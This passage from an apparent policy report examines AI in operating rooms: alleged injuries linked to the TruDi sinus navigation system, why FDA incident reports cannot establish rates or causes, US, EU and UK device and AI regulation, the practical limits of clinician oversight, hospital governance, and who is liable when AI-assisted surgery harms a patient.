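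No well-sourced public account describes a clinician asking a chatbot for treatment advice during an operation and acting on the answer. Kahyaoglu and colleagues came close, but they uploaded their liver transplant screenshots after the operations were over.

Clinicians may be using chatbots during operations despite the lack of documented cases. An anaesthetist can type a question into a phone in a few seconds, and neither the question nor the answer would normally enter the patient's record. Nobody would have much reason to report advice that helped, and a clinician whose patient was harmed might not mention the advice or realise that it had caused the harm. We therefore can't estimate from published cases how often clinicians use chatbots this way or how often it goes wrong.

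### TruDi and the alleged injuries

The most serious allegations of harm from AI in the operating room concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. It tracks the position of an instrument and shows it on a scan of the patient's head. The sinuses are close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, so an error in the displayed position can be dangerous.

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi. According to Surgical Robotics Technology, one new function labels structures such as the eyes and brain so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument gets close. Another calculates the shortest path that reaches a target without crossing bone. These functions are task-specific, and TruDi is not a language model.

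Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared the reports about TruDi that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after TruDi began using AI. During TruDi's roughly three years on the market without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After AI was added, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025.

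Most of these injuries allegedly happened after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one report, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, a surgeon inflated a small balloon in the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses to widen it. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swollen brain.

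Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023. According to her lawsuit, a carotid artery burst and she had a stroke the same day. The suit also alleges that Acclarent added AI partly as a marketing tool and accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. It claims the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these allegations, and a court order kept the supporting material confidential.

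The same surgeon performed both operations. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014, and his lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Two injuries under one surgeon are hard to interpret because the cases may have shared factors other than the software.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and the injuries. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation.

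### Why incident reports can't establish a rate

The rise in reports looks dramatic. Eight reports in three years is 2.7 a year, while 100 reports in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. But the number of reports depends on several things besides how dangerous the device is:

reports = operations × incidents per operation × share of incidents reported × reports per incident

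If hospitals used TruDi in three times as many operations after 2021 and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if each operation were as safe as before. If use stayed the same and staff became less likely to report problems, a ninefold rise in reports would mean that incidents had risen more than ninefold. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing the number of operations and the share of incidents reported.

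The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event, so the number of reports can exceed the number of events. The agency says reports often lack detail and warns against assigning blame from them alone. A report may come from someone who saw only part of what happened, and companies can have details removed to protect trade secrets.

Broader counts have the same problem. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may also involve AI faults, since a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place on a screen may not know which part of the system failed. A mention of software doesn't show that the AI was at fault either, because most of a device's software may have nothing to do with machine learning.

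### Why they can't establish a cause

An investigator trying to prove that the AI caused an injury would have to show that the injury would probably not have happened without it. Surgeons can damage an artery even when the navigation is accurate or when they aren't using any. Navigation can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the team has to align the scan with the patient's head before the operation, and a small error in that step shifts every position on the screen.

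Such errors seem to be common. In UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), the surgeon Martin Citardi said the ideal error was below 1 mm but the error in practice seemed to exceed 1.5 mm. Some surgeons reported more than 3 mm. Citardi's team used TruDi to study the problem. An error of 3 mm could place an instrument on the wrong side of a thin wall of bone even if the AI had labelled every structure correctly.

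Most of the injury reports concern alleged errors in the position of the instrument, while the AI functions described at launch label anatomy and plan a path, so the fault could lie in the older tracking technology. But the 2021 update could also have changed how the parts worked together, or a wrong label or path could have made a surgeon trust a wrong position. To determine the cause, an investigator would need the device's logs, the software version, the scan, the alignment check and preferably the video of the operation, and a short incident report rarely contains all of these.

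An investigation can greatly change the number of failures attributed to a device. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying the data or to confused users. Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain every incident fully, so an independent review would be more convincing.

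Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence than single reports, because a company or regulator has found a problem serious enough to correct. Reuters cites a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The study covered AI devices in general, not just surgical ones, and a recall doesn't necessarily mean a patient was hurt.

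Incident reports are still worth collecting, since a cluster of similar ones can help investigators decide what to examine. The TruDi reports justify a close examination of the device, including a comparison of injuries per operation before and after the 2021 update. Even this weak warning system may be missing for chatbots, because a hospital may not know that anyone used a chatbot.

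## Which rules apply before use: device law and human oversight

The FDA receives reports about TruDi because the law treats it as a medical device, and device makers must report certain injuries. They must also meet safety requirements before they sell a product. Makers of software that falls outside the legal definition of a device have neither duty. The definition therefore largely determines whether anyone other than the company and the hospital checks a model's advice before clinicians use it. The same definition applies to language models and task-specific models.

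### Four conditions for an exemption in the United States

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software (software that informs a clinician's decision) from the American definition of a medical device. The maker must intend the software to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
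- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but companies usually base their plans on it.

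The first condition rules out nearly every system that reads live data. The FDA counts any picture taken for a medical purpose as a medical image, and identifying normal or abnormal structures as analysis. A company that sold *SurgStream* or Surg-R1 for use during operations would therefore be selling a device. Software that interprets an electrocardiogram or the pulse waveform from an artery would also be a device.

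Turning the measurements into text probably doesn't stop the software from being a device. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. It gives the example of software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate figures from a patient's record and alerts staff to signs of deterioration, and it classifies that software as a device. The written summaries in *AnesTRACE* also contain trends, so a commercial product that used them would probably be a device. A product that used a screenshot of the monitor would probably be one too, because the screenshot usually shows waveforms.

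A single blood pressure reading, however, is ordinary medical information. Suppose an anaesthetist types in the patient's age, the operation and one low reading, and asks what could explain it. Software made for such questions could meet the first condition, and if it answered with a list of possible causes, it could also meet the second and third. Its status would then depend on whether the anaesthetist could check the answer.

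### When there is no time to check

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show when patient information is missing, and put the most relevant facts first so that the clinician isn't overloaded. At a March town hall, an FDA official confirmed that a language model may qualify if it allows this kind of review (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). That could be difficult for a product built on a general model whose developer does not disclose the training data.

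The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks, such as those in an emergency, meets the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice, even if it is well explained. Until January 2026, the agency applied this test under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the move left the overall approach unchanged. The FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

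The FDA's examples show roughly which software it regulates. Software that estimates the risk of death in the 90 days after a lung transplant, to help with planning, can go unregulated, but software that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action, cannot. The FDA also classes as a device a program that uses no live data, only a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level of the heart drug digoxin, to recommend an antidote if poisoning is likely. By the same reasoning, a program intended to recognise malignant hyperthermia from typed signs and recommend dantrolene would also be a device.

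Software that gives a single specific recommendation normally fails the third condition. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception would not apply to a recommendation to give dantrolene, even though it may be the only right drug, because the decision is urgent and the software would therefore fail the fourth condition.

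Use in an acute setting does not by itself rule out exemption from device regulation. At the town hall, the FDA official said that some software that predicts harm within 24 hours might still qualify. A tool for planning an anaesthetic the day before would have a good chance of exemption. A question about a patient whose temperature is slowly falling during surgery is harder to classify. Alerts are not automatically exempt, and under the guidance an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device, so a proactive alert about bleeding would almost certainly be one too.

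The FDA justifies its position by saying that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, and cites a 2004 conference paper. This is plausible but untested for language models. The rule makes sense even if the claim is wrong, because a clinician who has no time to check advice cannot safeguard against errors in it.

### No authorised language model so far

Software that counts as a device can still be sold, but its maker has to meet requirements that depend on the risk. In September 2026 MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which produces new text or images. The FDA had given a few generative products "breakthrough" status, which is not authorisation, including tools that draft chest X-ray reports. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the publication that most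 generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for views on a new approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is a discussion paper, not a draft rule. Comments closed on 19 October. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the central idea is to judge risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Advice on treating a sudden collapse would be near the top of the second scale even if a human made every decision.

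The FDA suggests testing generative devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals test doctors, with benchmarks first and then confirmation in clinical use. Its reason is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The results would depend heavily on which benchmarks the agency accepted. In *AnesTRACE*, for example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on single decisions than on successive ones.

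Many products will also rely on another company's general model, which that company may update at any time. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asks how the maker could detect and respond to such updates. Developers of general models could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, but this would help only if they kept it current. A hospital would still need to know when the model behind its assistant had changed.

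The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be risky for surgical advice, because some of the worst injuries are so rare that a dangerous product could be in use for a long time before anyone noticed a pattern.

### What device makers, hospitals and physicians want

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement predates it. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that the FDA already had the powers it needed to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures. When the FDA asked in late 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, AdvaMed and other industry groups again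 favoured existing controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them. It also asks the agency not to extend the word "device" to software that falls outside the legal definition.

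Hospitals take a middle position. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025), speaking for nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, warned in a letter on the earlier request that existing rules do not fully account for biased models, invented facts and performance that changes over time. But, as 24x7 reports, it also asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and fit new requirements into existing rules, and pointed out that rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients lack resources.

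Physicians' groups want developers to take more responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups lobbied the FDA in October to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association calls for oversight based on risk.

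Each group would like someone else to do more of the work, but the providers have a good argument for having developers do more of the testing. A developer can measure a model's error rate by running thousands of cases, which an anaesthetist cannot do from a few answers. But the developer cannot see when a hospital has put the screen behind the anaesthetist or given the tool to unsupervised trainees. At an earlier meeting of the FDA's advisers, which RAPS also covered, panel members disagreed about whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable. For advice during surgery, manufacturers have to be accountable for testing the model, and health systems for how it is set up and who uses it.

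New rules may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents followed years later.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the four American conditions. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in risk class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Advice during an operating-room crisis would probably be in one of the two higher classes.

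The class also determines how the EU's AI Act applies. An AI system that is a medical device counts as "high-risk" if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Devices in class IIa and above generally need this assessment, so a model that advised an anaesthetist on treatment would be high-risk. The Act separately lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk.

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Hospitals must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system must also record events automatically, and hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

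These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. For the separately listed systems, including emergency triage, the new date is 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly, so the requirements could change again.

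In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software's advice is a reason to exempt the software from device rules, but the FDA presumes that clinicians can't check it when a decision is urgent. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those for emergencies. A maker could comply by adding a stop button and a clear display, but an anaesthetist might still have no time to use either.

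Great Britain relies mainly on medical device regulations from 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. As in the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends. In a 2023 blog post, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one adapted for medical purposes is likely to be. In 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

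### The chatbot on a phone

Because device law depends on a product's intended purpose, it may not cover a general chatbot that a doctor uses for medical advice. An anaesthetist can ask a chatbot why a patient's blood pressure is falling and follow the answer, but no device regulator need have reviewed the chatbot if the company did not intend it for that purpose. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit, and the agency does not regulate how doctors practise medicine. In the EU, too, general-purpose software is not a medical device merely because someone uses it in a hospital.

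A model would probably count as a medical device if the company advertised it for crises in the operating room, but probably not if a doctor just finds it useful there. The same model could therefore give the same answer to the same question with or without having gone through device review.

This may also discourage safer designs. In *AnesTRACE*, a model made serious errors much more often when it could not request information about the patient. A company that connects its model to the monitor and the patient's record will probably need authorisation, while one that leaves the doctor to type in a few facts from memory may not. There is good reason for device rules to cover the connected system, since it could mislead many clinicians at once. But as long as no such system is authorised, clinicians who want help from a language model can only use one that works with less information about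 the patient.

Regulators could close part of the gap by considering how people actually use general chatbots, and some patient advocates want the FDA to oversee these chatbots whatever their advertised purpose. But regulating every possible medical question would be hard, and a hospital ban might lead staff to use chatbots secretly on their phones. For now, only the hospital can control this use.

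### What a clinician needs to overrule advice

Human oversight means a person's practical ability to understand, check, override or stop a system while it is in use. Clinicians can exercise it only if they have time, competence, visible evidence and authority. A rule that "the doctor makes the final decision" provides only the authority.

The time available to check a model's advice depends on the problem. Before clipping the cystic duct, a surgeon can stop, clean the lens and look again, so oversight is realistic. When a patient is bleeding heavily, the anaesthetist may have seconds, and a slow answer leaves even less time to check it.

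Whoever checks a model's answer has to know enough about that particular question to judge it. A surgeon can judge whether a highlighted structure is the bile duct but may not know whether a dose of adrenaline is right. The people who would gain most from advice are often the least able to spot a bad answer. A junior anaesthetist, for example, may know the usual dose of adrenaline but not the exception for local anaesthetic toxicity.

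The clinician also needs to see the evidence behind a recommendation. If a model recommends a drug because the heart is pumping weakly, it should show the reading and when it was taken, so that the anaesthetist can compare it with the monitor. This works less well when the model leaves something out. An independent checklist is probably a better safeguard against omissions than reading the model's answer more closely.

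Even when everyone on a team is competent, it can be unclear who has the authority to reject a model's advice. A nurse may notice that the advice conflicts with the patient's allergy but hesitate to contradict a surgeon who agrees with it. If the advice concerns both the anaesthetic and the operation, the team needs to know who can reject it. A hospital can also weaken this authority by accident, for instance by requiring a written reason when staff ignore an alert but not when they follow it.

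Even under good conditions, human oversight blocks some safe recommendations along with the unsafe ones. In the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Suppose anaesthetists did equally well with GPT-6 Astra, which made serious errors in 17.5% of successive decisions. For every 100 recommendations, they would stop about 14 or 15 unsafe ones and let 3 through. They would also stop about 24 safe ones, which is more than the number of unsafe ones they would stop.

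This is only an illustration, because the two studies tested different decisions, and anaesthetists in a crisis would probably catch fewer errors. But it shows why a hospital can't make an unreliable model safe just by having a doctor check its advice. When a clinician has no time to check, safety has to come mainly from testing the model before use and limiting what it may recommend.

### What a hospital can do

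Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics, told the FDA's advisers that local governance was probably more important than national governance. A hospital would first approve specific uses rather than a product in general. It might allow a model to retrieve the hospital's malignant hyperthermia checklist and the location of the dantrolene, or to suggest causes of low blood pressure for an anaesthetist to consider. It could prohibit using the same model to confirm that a duct is safe to cut. Staff also need clear rules on using chatbots on their own phones, including what patient data they may enter.

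Each approved use needs a local test, because accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital, as it did for Surg-R1 in Shanghai. The team could first run the model silently on its own operations, as the Strasbourg researchers did with SurgFlow, and compare the advice with experts' judgments. It could then test in a simulator whether staff notice planted errors under pressure. Software can enforce some limits, for example by blocking doses outside a set range, as the fixed checks did in Li and colleagues' ventilator system.

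The team should also rehearse what to do if the system fails. When the London pituitary software failed, the surgeons could operate without it. A team that depended on a model for warnings might be in a worse position, especially if the model failed without any visible sign. The display should therefore show when the system has lost its data or stopped working, and someone should be responsible for telling the team.

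A useful log would record the question, the data the model received, its full answer, the model's version, and the times of the question and answer. It should also record who saw the answer and what they did. Incident reports like those about TruDi rarely contain this much detail. The EU's minimum retention period of six months may be too short, because a patient may seek compensation years later. Hospitals could store the log with the anaesthetic record, under the same privacy rules.

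Logging every use, including uneventful ones, also lets the hospital count how often staff relied on the system, which incident reports don't show. The hospital could then review a random sample of answers as well as those that preceded an injury. If reviewers find no serious errors in 100 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. They would need about 300 answers without a serious error to bring that upper limit down to 1%. Reviewers should restart the count when the supplier changes the model, because the old results may no longer apply.

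Testing and monitoring a model takes staff and money. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like hers examine their AI tools closely, but that nobody has settled who must make sure performance doesn't decline. Owens thinks vendors should do it and says this is "not always happening". Smaller hospitals could share test cases and results. A hospital that can't afford to test and monitor a model's treatment advice can still restrict the model to work that staff have time to check, such as preparing for an operation the day before.

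## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Careful testing makes injuries less likely. A patient who is still injured usually has to bring a legal claim and prove that someone else is responsible in order to get compensation.

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant built on a vision-language model. During a gallbladder removal, the assistant reports that the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. The surgeon clips and cuts what looks like the cystic duct, but it is the common bile duct. The patient needs a major operation to rebuild the duct and can't work for a year.

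The patient could claim against the surgeon for negligence, against the hospital for the surgeon's negligence or its own, and against the developer for a defective product. These kinds of claim predate AI, and the same rules cover language models and task-specific models, but it is much less certain how courts will apply them to AI advice. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a panellist told physicians that they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes and warned that they could face more malpractice claims while clear precedents are lacking.

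### The claim against the surgeon

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the surgeon owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused an injury. Each point must be more likely than not. In the bile-duct case, the surgeon clearly owed a duty, and causation is fairly easy to prove because the duct would probably be intact if the surgeon had stopped.

It is hard to decide whether the surgeon met the standard of care. Cutting the wrong duct does not by itself prove negligence, since competent surgeons occasionally do it. In England, surgeons have a defence if a responsible body of surgeons would have acted in the same way and had a logical basis for doing so. American courts also rely heavily on expert witnesses. The experts would watch the video of the operation and say whether a competent surgeon would have clipped the duct.

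If fat still covered the triangle the surgeon should have cleared, the assistant's approval would give the surgeon little protection, because a competent surgeon could see the problem. The approval matters more when the view is ambiguous, as in the SAGES test videos on which experts disagreed. If a surgeon judged such a view adequate and a well-tested assistant agreed, the surgeon could argue that the decision was reasonable.

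The surgeon's liability would also depend partly on what they knew about the assistant. Nearly half of the approvals by Xiang and colleagues' model were wrong, and a surgeon who knew of such a figure would struggle to defend relying on the approval alone. They would have a better excuse if the hospital had never given them an error rate.

An English case from 1986, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, is a useful comparison. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, then asked a senior colleague to check it, but the colleague missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor had met the standard of care by asking for the check, and that the senior colleague had been negligent.

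A surgeon can ask a language model to check the anatomy, but software cannot be negligent or pay compensation. Either the surgeon remains responsible, or the patient has to show that the hospital or the developer did something wrong. If the surgeon acted reasonably and the patient cannot prove that either of the others was at fault, the patient gets no compensation.

### How AI could raise the standard and mislead the surgeon

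Cahill, MacAonghusa and Duffourc (2026), in *Surgery is Thinking*, argue that AI could change what counts as a reasonable mistake. They start from the idea that perception is partly prediction. A surgeon compares the video with the anatomy they expect, and can see what should be there instead of what is. Software that clears smoke from the picture is just a tool, but software that helps with decisions can become part of the surgeon's own thinking if it is always available, it is easy to use and the surgeon accepts its output automatically.

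AI could raise the standard of care. Today, mistaking one duct for another may be a reasonable human error. Cahill and colleagues think it could become a breach if an AI system that improves such decisions was available and a reasonable surgeon would have used it. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) also says the standard may come to include AI.

The evidence doesn't yet support such a standard for the critical view. No trial has shown that an AI system prevents bile duct injuries, and the published models still classify many inadequate views as adequate. A surgeon who operates without AI is therefore unlikely to be negligent for that reason alone. A large trial showing a clear benefit could change this.

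AI could also distort the surgeon's perception. If an overlay colours the wrong duct green, the surgeon may stop looking for signs of the error. Cahill and colleagues argue that a surgeon could be liable for failing to recognise this influence, and that reasonable use of AI includes guarding against over-reliance.

This duty is hard to meet because people often don't notice automation bias as it happens. Training did not protect the Pakistani physicians from it. A fixed routine would be easier to follow and to prove in court. For example, the surgeon could say aloud whether the view is adequate before turning on the display.

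Surgeons could therefore face claims for ignoring a good system or for trusting a bad one. In both cases, the test is whether the surgeon acted reasonably given what was known at the time. Cahill and colleagues add that courts must judge whether relying on AI was reasonable, regardless of whether the advice proved correct. A surgeon who reasonably followed wrong advice may therefore not be negligent. Carelessly following correct advice breaches the standard, but the patient has no claim unless an injury resulted.

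Recorded video creates a further problem, which Cahill and colleagues call a "liability trap". A reviewer who knows the patient was injured will find the common bile duct more easily than the surgeon did. An AI system that analyses the recording may mark anatomy that no unaided surgeon could have recognised at the time. A fair review would show experts only the live picture and the assistant's output as the surgeon saw them, preferably without telling the experts the outcome.

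### The claim against the hospital

Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. The patient has to prove the surgeon's negligence but not any separate fault by the hospital. In England, patients treated by the National Health Service normally claim against the hospital trust, not the surgeon. Many American surgeons are independent contractors, so the hospital may not be liable for their negligence, although some courts make an exception if the patient reasonably believed that the surgeon worked for the hospital.

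AI can leave a gap in a hospital's liability for negligence by its staff. If the surgeon reasonably relied on the assistant, the surgeon was not negligent. The assistant's error does not count as staff negligence either, because software isn't an employee.

The patient would then have to prove that the hospital itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital must maintain safe equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee the care they give and adopt adequate rules. Other states differ in how far they recognise such duties. In the bile-duct case, the patient might show that the hospital never tested the assistant on operations performed there, or ignored surgeons' complaints about it.

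A patient will have difficulty proving that a hospital managed a language model poorly, because the hospital holds most of the records. The patient also has to show that better management would probably have prevented the injury. Even a careful hospital could have missed the problem, because a local test may be too small to reveal a rare error.

A hospital's choice of product may be easier to criticise. Medical Brief quotes Derek Angus, who took part in a 2025 summit on AI in health care, as saying that the best-evaluated tools are the least adopted. A hospital that bought an untested assistant when a well-tested one was available would have to explain why. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly.

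### The claim against the developer

American product liability law covers three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when one copy differs from the design, which is rare in software. It has a design defect when it is too dangerous even if built as planned, and in many states the patient has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The third kind is an inadequate warning or instruction.

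One wrong answer does not prove a design defect, because every model makes some mistakes. The patient would need experts to examine the error rates and propose a better design. The experts might argue that the assistant should never approve a view while tissue covers the triangle, however good the rest of the view. The developer could reply that a stricter assistant would also reject many adequate views, as Xiang and colleagues found.

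Causation is much harder to prove against the developer than against the surgeon, because the patient has to show that the surgeon would probably not have clipped without the assistant's approval. The Spanish experiment with family doctors shows how difficult that could be, since wrong suggestions probably caused only about 30% of the mistakes that doctors shared with the assistant. The doctors would probably have made the rest anyway.

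Every patient with no other evidence would lose, even those whom the assistant's advice had harmed, because 30% is less than the required 50%. Statistics alone would be enough only if wrong advice more than doubled the rate of the mistake. The Spanish result concerns diagnosis and could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish the share for surgery. A patient may also have better evidence, such as audio of the surgeon hesitating until the assistant gave its approval.

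In the United States, if the FDA has approved a device through premarket approval, its strictest process, federal law blocks most state-law claims that the design or warnings should have been different. Products cleared as similar to an existing device generally don't have this protection. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, which advises clinicians on risk, lists this kind of block among the factors that affect a patient's chance of redress, along with how easy it is to prove negligence and causation.

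Developers can also use the learned-intermediary defence. A company that makes a prescription drug or a medical device usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risk for that patient. If that warning was adequate, the patient's claim about warnings fails. The defence generally doesn't apply to claims about design defects.

In the bile-duct case, the developer might point to an instruction that surgeons must always confirm the anatomy themselves. The patient could answer that this warning was inadequate if the developer knew that a quarter of the assistant's approvals were wrong and didn't say so. The patient would still have to show that the surgeon would have acted differently after a better warning.

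The defence also assumes that the doctor can act on the warning. A surgeon can't find out why the model approved the anatomy, and may not have time to look at it again. These are good reasons to limit the defence for AI advice, but it is unclear whether courts will accept them.

### What the Alabama court decided about HeartWise

In 2023 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled on a case in which a patient died after heart screening with HeartWise software. The software compared test results with fixed protocols and was not a language model. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The judgment itself (Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*) is more complicated and less favourable to the developer.

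In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Alabama. His father had died of an inherited heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had it too. The clinic licensed HeartWise's programme of up to 31 tests. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into the software.

The report listed the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors said that nobody interpreted the actual images before Sampson died. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect gave him a clean bill of health. He died in October of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

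His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge dismissed all the claims before trial. On appeal, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against HeartWise, and no justice dissented on that point.

One reason was the licence, which gave the clinic final authority over patient care, so HeartWise was responsible only for supplying the software, entering the data correctly and returning the report. The widow also neither alleged nor had evidence that HeartWise had entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols. Her lawyers argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but the original complaint did not include that claim and her experts had not supported it. Her own cardiologist said the programme was meant for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic, not HeartWise, for using it on a man of 29.

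The court also reasoned that the errors she described, such as misreading scans and not referring Sampson to a specialist, were failures of medical care. Alabama's malpractice statute governs such failures, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

The court revived the claim that HeartWise's advertising was fraudulent, because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied partly on its website. One justice dissented, noting that Sampson had written on a clinic form that he had heard about the programme from his sister. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors, but only because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. It didn't decide whether anyone had been negligent or dishonest.

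The decision therefore doesn't mean that a licence protects a developer from liability for faulty software. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it treated accurate protocols as HeartWise's responsibility. In the bile-duct case, the patient could allege that kind of mistake because the assistant itself wrongly reported the critical view. To avoid the widow's difficulties, the patient would have to allege from the start that the design was faulty and find an expert to support the claim.

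The revived fraud claim is a warning about marketing, but it may not help many surgical patients, because it depended on evidence that Sampson had seen the website. Most people having a gallbladder removed have probably never heard of the software used in the operating room.

A later ruling, outside medicine, was more favourable to the people suing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product at all. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible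 for what their AI systems do. The Florida ruling is consistent with his claim, but HeartWise offers only limited support for it.

### Four changes to the bile-duct case

Suppose first that the assistant correctly warned that the view was inadequate, and the surgeon clipped anyway. The surgeon is the most exposed to liability, along with the hospital if it employs the surgeon. The developer is fairly safe because the warning was correct. The legal test is well settled, but a court would still have to decide whether ignoring this warning was unreasonable.

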